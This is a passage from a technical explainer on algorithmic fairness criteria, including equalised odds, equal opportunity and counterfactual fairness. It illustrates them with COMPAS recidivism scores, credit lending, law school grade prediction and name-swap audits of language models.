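One threshold per group is enough to enforce equal opportunity. A lender codes reliable borrowers as Y = 1, so it looks for thresholds that give each group the same true positive rate, which are points at the same height on the groups' ROC curves. Broward County would instead equalize false positive rates, using points directly above one another. In ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate for black defendants is 45% at a threshold of 4 and 16% at a threshold of 7. A threshold in between would match the white rate of 23.5%, with a random draw among defendants who share one score if necessary. This should miss fewer future arrestees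 than clearing flagged defendants at random.

Equalised odds is harder to achieve, because two groups' curves may not cross at a useful point. The county can solve this by using two thresholds within a group. It flags everyone above both thresholds and no one below both, and flags those in between with a fixed probability. This lets it reach any point under that group's curve, so it can choose any point that lies under every group's curve. The best of these points form the lower envelope of the curves, where the true positive rate at each false positive rate is the lowest that any group's curve reaches.

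*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that using a lottery to equalise error rates between groups creates inequality between individuals. Two people of the same race with the same score can get different labels by chance. The odds also depend on the group, so a black defendant can get a lottery that is not available to a white defendant with the same score.

Hardt and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method. If a score gives each person's true probability of the outcome, given their features and group, then no classifier satisfying equalised odds, even one trained from scratch with fairness in mind, has a lower expected loss than the best one obtained by adjusting the score. For an imperfect score, the extra loss is at most 2√2 · d, where d is the largest difference between the real and ideal scores in the share of people above a threshold, taken over every threshold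 and every combination of group and outcome. The same results hold for equal opportunity. They guarantee only that the adjusted classifier is close to the best that the available features allow, which may still be poor. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting outputs only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

This post-processing method is practical because it works on a finished model and needs only aggregate counts to set the probabilities. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes post-processing as a standard way to constrain error rates. The free library Fairlearn includes a version called ThresholdOptimizer. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses this version for tests in eight domains because a company can attach it to any classifier already in use.

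### What it cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The scores ran from 300 to 850. The protected attribute was race, with four groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and white. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months.

The study imagines a lender that breaks even when 82% of its borrowers do not default, which is the rate at a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans. A loan to a defaulter then costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away a reliable borrower. Five policies were compared on the profit they would bring:

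| Policy | Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | The most profitable threshold for each race | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of non-defaulters qualifies in each race | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | The same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify in each race | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The same share of all people qualifies in each race | 69.8% |

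Under the two most profitable policies, black people who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than other non-defaulters did. Under demographic parity, they found it easier. Equal opportunity removed the gap and reduced profit by 7.2%, less than a quarter of the reduction under demographic parity.

Equalised odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best for white people. Equal opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy to turn away white defaulters, but equalised odds requires it to classify every group as badly as the one it predicts worst. The lender also lent more cautiously under equalised odds, so non-defaulters of every race found it slightly harder to get a loan.

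These percentages are for a stylised lender. Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any account because it better illustrates the differences between the criteria. The chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2% at the same cutoff, so a real lender's losses could look quite different. The criteria's ranking by profit can also change. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt simulate a bank that earns $300 on a good loan and loses $700 on a bad one. The two groups in the simulation repay equally often but have different score distributions, and equal opportunity is slightly less profitable than demographic parity.

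### Unequal error rates under equal treatment

False positive rates can differ between groups even when the court applies the same standard to everyone and every risk estimate is exactly right, so a gap alone doesn't show that the court applied a harsher standard to one group.

A court can treat equally risky people identically and still have different false positive rates for different groups. For example, each person in two groups of 100 might have either a 20% or a 60% chance of rearrest, and the court, knowing each person's chance, flags anyone above 50%. The first group has 50 people at each risk level. On average, 40 of the lower-risk people and 20 of the higher-risk people are not rearrested. Only the higher-risk people are flagged, so the false positive rate is 20 / 60 = 33%. The second group has 80 lower-risk and 20 higher-risk people, of whom 64 and 8 are not rearrested on average.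 Its false positive rate is 8 / 72 = 11%, a third of the first group's.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether two groups face the same standard depends on what happens to people close to the threshold. An error rate also includes people far from the threshold, so it partly reflects how risk is distributed within each group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports different base rates in Broward, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. When base rates differ, the distributions of risk must differ too, whichever features the model uses.

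The paper then estimates what equal false positive rates would require. It assumes that society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which makes 25% risk the right threshold for everybody. The best way to equalise the rates is then to set the threshold at 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. The printed text swaps these figures, but this must be a slip, because it later describes the threshold for white defendants as too strict. White defendants with a risk between 17% and 25% would be detained even though, under the paper's assumption, detaining them does more harm than good. Black defendants with a risk between 25% and 31% would go free, and the victims of any violent crimes they committed would mostly come from their own communities.

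That argument assumes that detention does the same social harm whoever is detained. The paper concedes that detaining black defendants might do more harm, which could justify separate thresholds. But those thresholds would not necessarily be the ones that equalise false positive rates.

A policy that hurts a group can lower its false positive rate. In the paper's hypothetical example, prosecutors begin charging people, most of them black, with minor drug offences, and the new defendants are low-risk and released before trial. In the Broward counts, adding 1,637 black defendants with low scores and no later arrest would lower the black false positive rate to the white rate of 23.5%, but all 805 black defendants who were wrongly flagged would still be flagged.

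*Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues that a higher false positive rate alone does not give a group's members grounds to complain of unfair procedure. In the two-group example, a person with a 60% risk has a 40% chance of being flagged and then not rearrested, whichever group they belong to. The group's false positive rate therefore does not measure any individual's risk of error.

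This argument is persuasive when the estimates are accurate and use all the available information. If a court could have told the careful members of one group from the reckless ones but did not, the careful members have reason to complain, and a high false positive rate can be a sign of this failure. It also matters whether the recorded outcome is reliable, since arrests may overstate one group's risk.

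### Who should pay for uncertainty?

Hardt and colleagues defend their criteria by arguing that somebody has to bear the consequences of imperfect prediction. In the example, the 20 people in the first group who are wrongly flagged look exactly like the 30 who will be rearrested. Better information might separate them, but only the decision maker can collect it. A lender that maximises profit has little reason to learn how to assess applicants from a small minority, and can simply reject most of them. If it must approve the same share of reliable borrowers in every group, it has to accept more bad loans from the group it understands worst, and it can reduce those losses by predicting better. Wattenberg and colleagues call this moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the applicants to the makers of the score.

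For court risk scores, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* disputes the premise that a model is least accurate for the group with more false positives. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who is rearrested was rated riskier than a randomly chosen person who is not. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5. In the model of violent rearrest, the AUC was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so worse information about black defendants did not cause their higher false positive rate.

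Less accurate risk estimates could even close the gap in false positive rates. The paper merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants into larger and larger groups and gave everyone in a group its average risk. The overall average was below the 25% threshold, so this moved many people under it. The false positive rates became equal when the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing. The black defendants still detained at that point were there because of bad luck in the grouping rather than because they were the riskiest.

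A developer can satisfy equal opportunity, as a court would use it, by merging people and so discarding information that distinguishes them. This is a serious problem for equal opportunity but much less of one for equalised odds, because merging people also lowers the share of future arrestees who are detained, which would show up in the true positive rates. The argument about incentives therefore supports equalised odds, the more demanding criterion, better than it supports equal opportunity. Lawmakers have shown some interest in equalised odds. The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* mentions a 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, that would have required pretrial risk assessments to have equal error rates across groups.

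### Two causal stories behind the same numbers

A second limit is that equalised odds, like every other criterion that uses only the outcome, the prediction and the group, cannot distinguish between some situations that call for different judgments. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious, because they ignore what the features mean and how they came about. The paper proves the limit by describing two such situations that produce identical statistics.

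In the first, a lender has two features. X₁ reveals a person's group, as the language spoken at home might. X₂, which might be financial activity, is related to group only through the outcome. The most accurate score is R = X₁ + X₂, which raises or lowers people's scores based on their group. This looks like profiling, and the obvious remedy is to use X₂ alone, which satisfies equalised odds.

In the second scenario, group membership affects a person's wealth, X₃, and the chance of repayment depends only on wealth. The most accurate score, R = X₃, does not use group membership directly, and many people would find it acceptable. But it violates equalised odds, and repairing it requires subtracting a term for group membership, which treats equally wealthy people differently because of their group.

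To make the statistics match, Hardt and colleagues code both the group A and the outcome Y as 1 or −1, and make the groups equally large. In the first situation, X₁ = A, and the good outcome occurs for 88% of the group with A = 1 and 12% of the other. X₂ is Y plus noise from a standard bell curve, so the log-odds of the good outcome, given both features, are 2(A + X₂). In the second situation, X₃ has the same distribution within each group as A + X₂ had in the first, and the log-odds of the good outcome given X₃ are 2X₃. The most accurate score therefore has the same distribution in both situations, and the same relationship to group and outcome.

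Any oblivious test must therefore give the same result for both scores. Both fail equalised odds, but both pass a test that checks only whether people with the same score have the same chance of the good outcome. Knowing the features does not help distinguish the two scenarios either, because a single data set with X₃ = X₁ + X₂ is consistent with both.

ProPublica's table also doesn't show why the false positive rates differ. COMPAS may rely on features that merely stand in for race, or race may have shaped people's circumstances in ways that actually make a new arrest more likely. Distinguishing between these explanations would require assumptions about which variables cause which. Hardt and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend treating a violation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination. They also point out that outsiders often have only such data to work with,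 because companies keep their formulas secret.

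## What does counterfactual fairness require, and how is it calculated?

Hardt and colleagues' two lenders had identical statistics produced by different causes, and telling such cases apart requires assumptions about what causes what. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) makes those assumptions part of its criterion, which calls a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Calculating this requires a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable depends on its causes.

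### Variables, background factors and equations

A structural causal model contains observable variables, such as race, prior arrests and the outcome. It also contains background factors, written U, which are causes that the model does not explain and that are usually unmeasured. One equation for each observable variable gives its value in terms of its direct causes and its background factors.

Here is an invented example, with numbers that do not come from Broward:

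X = 2A + U.

In a simple example, A is 1 for members of a heavily policed group and 0 for everyone else. X is the number of prior arrests on a person's record, and U is the number they would have had without the heavier policing. The heavier policing adds two arrests to each group member's record, so X = U + 2A.

The equation describes causation in one direction. Changing A changes X, but deleting an arrest from someone's record changes neither their group nor U. Modellers draw this as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect, here A → X ← U, and do not allow the arrows to form a loop. A variable is a descendant of A if it can be reached from A by following the arrows, so X is a descendant and U is not. If prior arrests made it harder to find work, employment would also be a descendant of A, even without a direct arrow from A.

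An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting A to 0 for everybody would remove two arrests from each group member's record. This is different from looking at the people who already have A = 0, because their background factors may differ from those of the group's members.

### From a person to their counterfactual

Suppose someone has A = 1 and five prior arrests. Kusner and colleagues would find out what the record would have been with A = 0 in three steps, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

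1. Infer the background factors from the person's data. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, U is 3.
2. Change the attribute by an intervention, so that A = 0.
3. Recompute everything downstream. X is now 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

With A = 0, this person would have had three arrests. A court that flags anyone with four or more arrests would flag the real person but not the counterfactual one, so a score based on X treats this person unfairly. The court could instead use U, calculated as X − 2A, as its score. That score is 3 in both cases, so the decision is the same at any threshold.

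The court needs to know A to calculate U, so the fair score in this example takes group membership as an input. It also gives different scores to people with identical records. Someone outside the group with five arrests has U = 5 and scores two points higher than the group member with five. Kusner and colleagues do not count this as a violation, because they compare a person with that person's counterfactual, not with someone else with the same record.

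Inferring U rarely gives a single number. Suppose heavy policing adds either one arrest or three, with equal probability. Someone with A = 1 and five arrests then has U = 4 or U = 2. If U = 2 is twice as common in the population as U = 4, this person has U = 2 with probability 2/3 and U = 4 with probability 1/3. So the counterfactual record has two arrests with probability 2/3 and four with probability 1/3.

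### The definition

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every set of features x and every attribute value a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. The subscript A←a′ stands for an intervention that sets A to a′. Read aloud, the formula goes: take a person with features x and attribute a, and infer what you can about their background factors. The chance that the model predicts y for them as they are must equal the chance that it would have predicted y had their attribute been a′, with everything the attribute causes changed accordingly.

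Both sides of the equation have the same condition to the right of the bar, because they describe the same real person. In demographic parity, the condition differs between groups. Counterfactual fairness would require a black defendant in Broward to have the same chance of being flagged as if the defendant had been white, after adjusting the criminal record, employment history and anything else race had affected.

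A weaker rule would require only that changing everybody's attribute not change the overall flag rate. Kusner and colleagues reject this rule because the rate could stay the same even if the model strongly favoured half the people and strongly disfavoured the other half.

Counterfactual fairness does not require accuracy, so a court that flagged everyone would satisfy it. Even a perfect predictor can violate it. Kusner and colleagues imagine a world in which qualified people get jobs unless they belong to a disfavoured group and meet a prejudiced employer, and in which people without jobs are more likely to default on loans. A lender that foresaw every default would satisfy equalised odds, as perfect classifiers always do. But it would pass on the employer's prejudice, because some of the people it turned down would have had a job, and a better chance of repaying, had they belonged to the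 other group.

### Why non-descendants are safe

A simple way to satisfy the definition is to base the prediction only on variables that are not descendants of A. The proof follows the three steps. Let W be the variables the prediction uses.

The background factors U are inferred from the same evidence, X = x and A = a, on both sides of the formula, so U has the same distribution on both sides. The intervention then replaces only the equation for A. Since no variable in W is downstream of A, none of the equations needed to compute W contains A. For any given value of U, W is therefore the same whether A is set to a or a′. Since U has the same distribution on both sides, so does W, and so does any prediction calculated from W.

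Background factors count as non-descendants of A, so the score U passes. The rule is sufficient but not necessary, because a predictor that uses a descendant of A can still be counterfactually fair if A's influence cancels out. For example, X − 2A uses X but subtracts exactly what A contributed.

The rule also permits some inputs that look wrong. A mother's race is a cause of her child's race, not an effect of it, so a model could use the mother's race to make predictions about the child. Kusner and colleagues reply that anyone who treats race as a protected attribute should treat the mother's race as one too. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) adds that choosing the protected attributes is a value judgement, which the definition leaves to people.

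### When leaving out race causes the unfairness

Kusner and colleagues' best-known example concerns car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to buy red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. An insurer that bases its prices only on the car's colour will overcharge members of this group.

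In the linear version of the example, X is a preference for red cars, U is aggressiveness and Y is the accident rate:

X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

If the insurer regresses Y on X alone, the coefficient is

λ = βγv_U / (α²v_A + β²v_U),

where v_U and v_A are the variances of U and A. The prediction λX contains the term λαA, so it changes with a driver's race. To put numbers on this, let α, β and γ all be 1, let U have a variance of 1, and let the two groups be the same size, which makes v_A one quarter. Then λ = 0.8. Belonging to the group raises the predicted accident rate by 0.8, as much as a whole standard deviation of extra aggressiveness would, although it has no effect on actual accidents.

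Now suppose the insurer includes race. The regression gives X a coefficient of γ/β and A a coefficient of −αγ/β, and the prediction becomes

(γ/β)(αA + βU) − (αγ/β)A = γU.

Race has dropped out of the prediction because the regression gives less weight to a red car when its owner belongs to the group that likes red cars anyway. Accidents in this example have nothing to do with race, but an insurer that ignored race would introduce unfairness.

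Adding race works here because race does not affect accidents, directly or indirectly, but it does not work in general. Kusner and colleagues contrast this example with a city that predicts arrests from where people live. Segregation has tied neighbourhood X to race, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more arrests there, so Y = γU + θX. A regression on X and A recovers γU + θX exactly, but this prediction still shifts by αθ when race changes. To be counterfactually fair, the city would have to base its predictions on U.

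The Broward County data are closer to the policing example than to the red car example, because Y records arrests. Equal opportunity takes those labels as given, so it cannot correct for differences in who gets caught.

### How much the modeller has to assume

Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption. Stronger assumptions let the predictor use more of the information in the data.

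At Level 1, the modeller uses only recorded features that are not descendants of the protected attribute. This requires knowing the rough causal order of the variables, but no equations. Few features qualify. In the Broward data, age and sex might, but prior arrests would almost certainly have to be excluded.

Level 2 adds a hidden variable that partly determines the recorded features, and infers its probable values for each person. Kusner and colleagues try this on New York police records of 38,609 stops of men in 2014. In their model, a hidden variable called "criminality" is independent of race, and both influence whether officers frisk, search or arrest someone, use force, or find a weapon. They say the model has no solid theoretical basis and is meant as an illustration.

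At Level 3, the modeller writes a full equation for each feature, setting it equal to a function of its causes plus an error term. The modeller then subtracts the function's value from the feature's recorded value and uses the remaining error as an input to the predictor. The score X − 2A is a Level 3 predictor.

The learning algorithm, called FairLearning, takes the causal model as given and works as follows:

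1. For each person in the training data, draw several values of U from its distribution given that person's X and A.
2. Replace the person's record with several copies, each containing one of the drawn values.
3. Train an ordinary model, such as a logistic regression or a neural network, to predict Y from U and any recorded non-descendants of A.
4. For a new person, draw values of U in the same way and average the resulting predictions.

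The algorithm still learns from Y, which may reflect past discrimination. But the trained model uses only U and the non-descendants as inputs, so it can reproduce only the patterns in Y that they predict. The difficulty lies in the causal model specified at the start. An anonymous NIPS referee of *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) doubted that the full procedure was necessary. The referee suggested using regression to remove the effects of race and sex from each feature, then combining what was left into one number.

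### Predicting law school grades

Kusner and colleagues tested the algorithm on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from race, sex, earlier grades (GPA) and entrance exam score (LSAT). They trained the models on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest.

"Counterfactual Fairness" assumes that race and sex affect GPA, LSAT scores and first-year grades, so Level 1 leaves no usable features. Its Level 2 model, Fair K, assumes that each student has a hidden level of knowledge, K, which follows a standard normal distribution and is independent of race and sex. GPA and first-year grades are each modeled as a weighted sum of K, race and sex plus noise, and the LSAT score as a random count whose average depends on all three. The algorithm infers K and predicts first-year grades from it alone.

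The Level 3 model, Fair Add, uses race and sex to predict each student's GPA and LSAT score separately, without needing a hidden variable. Its inputs are the two residuals, which measure how far the student's actual results are above or below those predictions.

| Model | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
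| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual grades, so lower is better. Compared with the full model, the error was 5.2% higher for Fair Add and 6.4% higher for Fair K. About half of Fair Add's increase comes from not using race and sex as direct inputs, since the unaware model, which also omits them, had an error 2.4% higher than the full model's.

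To test fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed the Level 2 model was true. They fitted it to the data and used it to generate GPA and LSAT scores for students with their actual race and sex, and again with a different race or sex. Then they compared the predicted grades. The full model's predictions shifted whenever race changed, and the unaware model's shifted too, though less. Neither model's predictions changed much when sex changed, because sex had little influence on GPA or LSAT scores in the fitted model. The weights for men and women were 0.93 and 1.06 for GPA, and both were 1.1 for the LSAT.

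Fair K could not fail this test, because the test generates its counterfactual students from the same equations that define K. The experiment therefore shows that if those equations are right, the ordinary models are unfair with respect to race, and avoiding this unfairness increases error by about 6%. Kusner and colleagues defend the design as standard practice in causal inference, where researchers usually assess a method on data that satisfy its assumptions. Another NIPS referee asked what happens when those assumptions fail, for instance when the features contain measurement errors or race affects different people differently.

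No one can tell from the data alone whether the equations are right. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, and that even experiments on every variable would not show which set is right. Some critics dispute that race can be treated as a cause.

### Allowing some effects and forbidding others

Counterfactual fairness requires removing every effect of the protected attribute, which is sometimes too strict. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, rejected a larger share of female than male graduate applicants because women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) regard an effect of sex that runs through the choice of department as fair, but direct discrimination by an admissions committee as unfair.

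Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness require only that the decision be the same as if the protected attribute A had been different along the unfair causal routes. To calculate this, *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) goes through the variables in causal order, using the changed value of A along the unfair routes and its real value along all others. If every route from A to the decision is treated as unfair, the result is ordinary counterfactual fairness.

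A single feature can carry both kinds of effect, so it is not enough to sort features into fair and unfair ones. Take an invented school where A is 1 for girls. A biased teacher takes four points off their marks, M. Girls also freely choose to take three more advanced courses than boys with the same marks, and everyone takes half a course more for each extra point:

M = 10 − 4A + E_M

L = 3A + 0.5M + E_L.

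L is the number of advanced courses, and E_M and E_L are the background factors. A girl with a mark of 8 and eight courses has E_M = 8 − 10 + 4 = 2 and E_L = 8 − 3 − 4 = 1. Chiappa and Gillam's method removes the unfair term, −4A, which raises her mark to 12 and her number of courses to 3 + 6 + 1 = 10. A university would use these two corrected numbers and would not use her sex directly. Ordinary counterfactual fairness would also remove the effect of her preferences, which would lower her corrected number of courses from 10 to 7.

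Other methods discard more information. One described by Chiappa and Gillam averages over every variable downstream of the attribute along an unfair route, so the prediction doesn't use this girl's own marks and courses. Recovering E_M and E_L keeps the information specific to her.

Someone still has to decide which routes are fair, and that can't be determined from the data. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) gives a medical example in which the choice seems easy. If black mothers have surgery during childbirth less often because their babies tend to be smaller, a hospital that takes the baby's weight into account is not discriminating. The choice is harder for prior arrests in Broward. If a court counted every effect of race through prior arrests as fair, it could approve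 a score based entirely on them, no matter how unequal the policing that led to them. Conditional demographic parity requires the same judgement when someone chooses which features to hold fixed.

### Why swapping a name is a different test

Many studies that cite counterfactual fairness run a much simpler test. They change a name or a word that indicates race, leave the rest of the file unchanged, and check whether the prediction changes. Fernandes Machado and colleagues call this a *ceteris paribus* (other things equal) comparison and distinguish it from the *mutatis mutandis* (with the necessary changes made) comparison that counterfactual fairness requires.

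The two tests can give opposite results. In the invented policing example, a score equal to X passes the swap test because it does not use A. But it is counterfactually unfair, because the person would have had fewer arrests outside the group. The score X − 2A is counterfactually fair but fails the swap test, because changing A from 1 to 0 while holding the record at five arrests raises the score from 3 to 5.

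Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, ran a swap test on eleven large language models. They wrote short case descriptions in ten fields, including sentencing, hiring and lending, and asked each model for a decision. Then they changed only the person's identity, for example from James Smith to Jamal Washington, and asked again. On average, 2.2% of decisions changed. Trivial edits, such as different punctuation, changed roughly 5%, so the smaller effect of swapping identities is not a sign of bias.

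They also built 200 pairs from ProPublica's COMPAS data, using defendants' real charges, ages and prior offences. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 7.5% of these pairs (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 12.0%). The interval includes 5%, so the result could be noise. Even a rate of zero would not have established counterfactual fairness, because the black and white versions of each defendant had the same prior record, and the test could not detect whether policing had lengthened it.

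The same problem affects how people interpret the results. In *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) trained a model on 2,533 criminal cases from one American city to predict what would happen at the next hearing. Citing Kusner and colleagues, they changed one feature at a time and held the others fixed. Changing a defendant's race moved the predicted probabilities by 0.09 percentage points on average, compared with 0.32 for changing the number of prior cases. They conclude that the model relies more on legally relevant information than on demographics. That fairly describes how the model uses its inputs, but if race affects how many prior cases a person has, some of the 0.32 is also an effect of race.

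Swap tests remain useful for detecting whether a decision maker reacts to race itself. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of job applications that were identical except for the names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, invited applicants with typically white names to interview 2.12 percentage points more often. The thirteen later models showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of typically black names.

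The result can depend on how the researchers set up the test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports no significant difference in any of 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage, after correcting for the number of tests. When models ranked several candidates, being listed first affected the results about as much as any demographic difference. Names are also a weak signal of race, and they suggest social class as well. Kusner and colleagues interpret name experiments as interventions on how others perceive a person's race, which is only one part of race.

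### Estimating counterfactuals with optimal transport

Recent methods are designed to calculate counterfactuals without writing out every equation in the causal model. Several use optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. For a single number such as a count of arrests, this usually means matching percentiles between the two distributions.

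Fernandes Machado and colleagues apply this along a causal graph, adjusting the features in causal order. For each feature, they find the person's percentile among members of the same group who have the same values for that feature's causes. They then take the value at that percentile in the other group, among members whose causes match the person's adjusted values. For example, someone at the 80th percentile for arrests in their own group would get the 80th-percentile figure for the other group. The percentile stands in for U, assuming a person would keep their rank if their group changed. An auditor can then run the model on the real and the adjusted features and count how many predictions change. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) does this with what it calls switch rates.

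In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) adjust a finished model's predictions instead of the features. They assume the modeller can infer a hidden trait, such as a student's ability, that is independent of the protected attribute. The method ranks each student's predicted grade among students of the same group and ability, finds the grade at that rank among students of the same ability in every group, and averages these grades, weighted by group size. Suppose a student is at the 70th percentile for her group and ability, where the predicted grade is 60, and the predicted grade at the same percentile and ability in the other group is 68. If her group makes up 25% of students and the other group 75%, her adjusted grade is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 68 = 66. A student at the same percentile and ability in the other group also gets 66.

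This is the quantile matching used for demographic parity, carried out separately at each level of ability. It differs slightly from Kusner and colleagues' three steps because the counterfactual student keeps her ability but gets a new random draw of luck, such as whether a noisy neighbour disturbed her homework. As a result, only the distribution of predictions has to match.

Since ability is continuous, the method sorts students into bands of similar ability. Students in a narrower band are more alike, but there are fewer of them. With the best band width, the guaranteed limit on unfairness shrinks roughly inversely with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as many students.

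Generali Lince and colleagues tested their method on black and white students in the law school data. They measured unfairness as the gap between the two groups' predictions at equal ability. When they inferred ability with Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model, their method removed 99% of the original model's unfairness and raised RMSE by 5.4%. Fair K removed slightly more unfairness but raised RMSE by 8.6%, because it discards everything except the inferred ability. When they inferred ability with a neural network, their method removed only 80% of the unfairness and Fair K removed 60%.

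Both sets of figures depend on the inferred ability being correct. If that estimate still reflects race, the method will compare black and white students who are not equal in ability, and bias can remain even when the measured unfairness is close to zero.

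## Can a causal model say what a defendant's score would have been had their race been different?

To test COMPAS for counterfactual fairness, an analyst first has to decide how a defendant's race could have affected the score. Race is not an input, so any effect must run through other things. A simple causal graph for Broward might have these arrows:

- from race to neighbourhood, because housing is segregated
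- from neighbourhood to policing, because police patrol some areas more than others, and from race to policing, if officers treat black and white residents of the same area differently
- from policing to prior arrests and to rearrest, because an offence leads to an arrest only if the police discover it
- from prior arrests to the score
- from age to prior arrests, the score and rearrest.

The crimes a person has actually committed also affect both kinds of arrest, but nobody has a full record of them, so they belong with the background factors.

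In this graph, neighbourhood, policing, prior arrests, the score and rearrest are all descendants of race. Age is the only recorded variable that is not, so a predictor that avoided descendants of race could use only age.

Even age may not be a safe input to a score. Race doesn't change a person's age, but Johndrow and Lum found that the two are related in the Broward data. One possible reason is that the data include only people who were booked into jail. If police arrest young black men for conduct they overlook in young white men, black defendants will be younger on average, and a score that penalises youth will reflect some of that difference. Ricardo Silva, who helped to develop counterfactual fairness, stresses the importance of this kind of selection bias in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

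### Arrests depend on where police go

In the policing example of Kusner and colleagues, a city uses arrest records to decide where to send officers, but those records leave out offenders who were not caught. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 200 offenders each, and police catch 30% of them in the neighbourhood they patrol heavily and 15% in the other. The city will count 60 arrests in the first and 30 in the second, and may conclude that the first has twice as much crime. If the city then sends more officers there, the gap in arrests will grow. A recidivism score trained on such records would rate people from the heavily patrolled neighbourhood as higher risk, because they have more prior arrests and a higher chance of rearrest. Checking the score against later arrests would not reveal the problem, because it could predict rearrest well even though conduct was the same in both neighbourhoods.

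Kusner and colleagues recommend basing the city's predictions on the background factor U, which covers both socioeconomic conditions and policing practices. Using U is fair only if neither depends on race. In the Broward graph above, policing is a descendant of race, so a predictor that relied on it would generally be unfair. Whether a predictor counts as fair can therefore depend on whether a variable such as policing is placed in the background or in the graph.

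They also calculate counterfactuals from their model of New York police stops. Police arrested 12.1% of the white men they stopped and 19.8% of the Black Hispanic men, the highest rate for any group. Under the fitted model, the 5,659 arrests would have been 3,722 if every man had been white and 6,439 if every man had been Black Hispanic. These figures look doubtful even on the model's own assumptions. The model treats "criminality" as independent of race, so if all 38,609 men had been white, police should have arrested about 12.1%, or roughly 4,670, rather than 3,722. Either the model fits the records poorly or the procedure undercounts arrests.

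### How much of the COMPAS gap is a direct effect?

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) define discrimination as an effect of race along forbidden causal routes. In their graph for the COMPAS data, race affects rearrest both directly and through prior convictions, with age and sex as background causes. For illustration, they treat the route through prior convictions as fair, so only the direct effect counts as discrimination.

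To estimate the effect of race on rearrest other than through prior convictions, the researchers fitted a large collection of decision trees to the records of black and white defendants. Changing a defendant's race from white to black, while leaving prior convictions as they would have been for a white defendant, multiplied the odds of rearrest by 1.3. They then refitted the model, rejecting any version in which this ratio fell outside 0.95 to 1.05. Accuracy dropped from 67.8% to 66.4%, whereas deleting race lowered it to 64.0%.

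Northpointe's formula is secret, so Nabi and Shpitser trained a model to imitate it, predicting whether a defendant's COMPAS score was high or low from prior convictions, age and sex. The odds ratio for this imitation was 2.1, which means a white defendant with a 30% chance of a high score would have had a 47% chance if black. Their best guess is that Northpointe's model is "severely discriminatory".

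Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, use a fuller graph in which race also affects juvenile offences and the severity of the charge. Age and sex are correlated with race but not caused by it, and the part of the gap that comes from them is called spurious. Their method splits the gap between non-white and white defendants into three parts that add up to the whole. In percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, the parts are:

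| Route | Gap in Northpointe's predictions | Gap in recorded reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.1 ± 2.6 |
| Through the criminal record and charge | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 5.1 ± 1.2 |
| Through age and sex (spurious) | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 3.2 ± 1.5 |
| Total | 17.5 | 8.2 |

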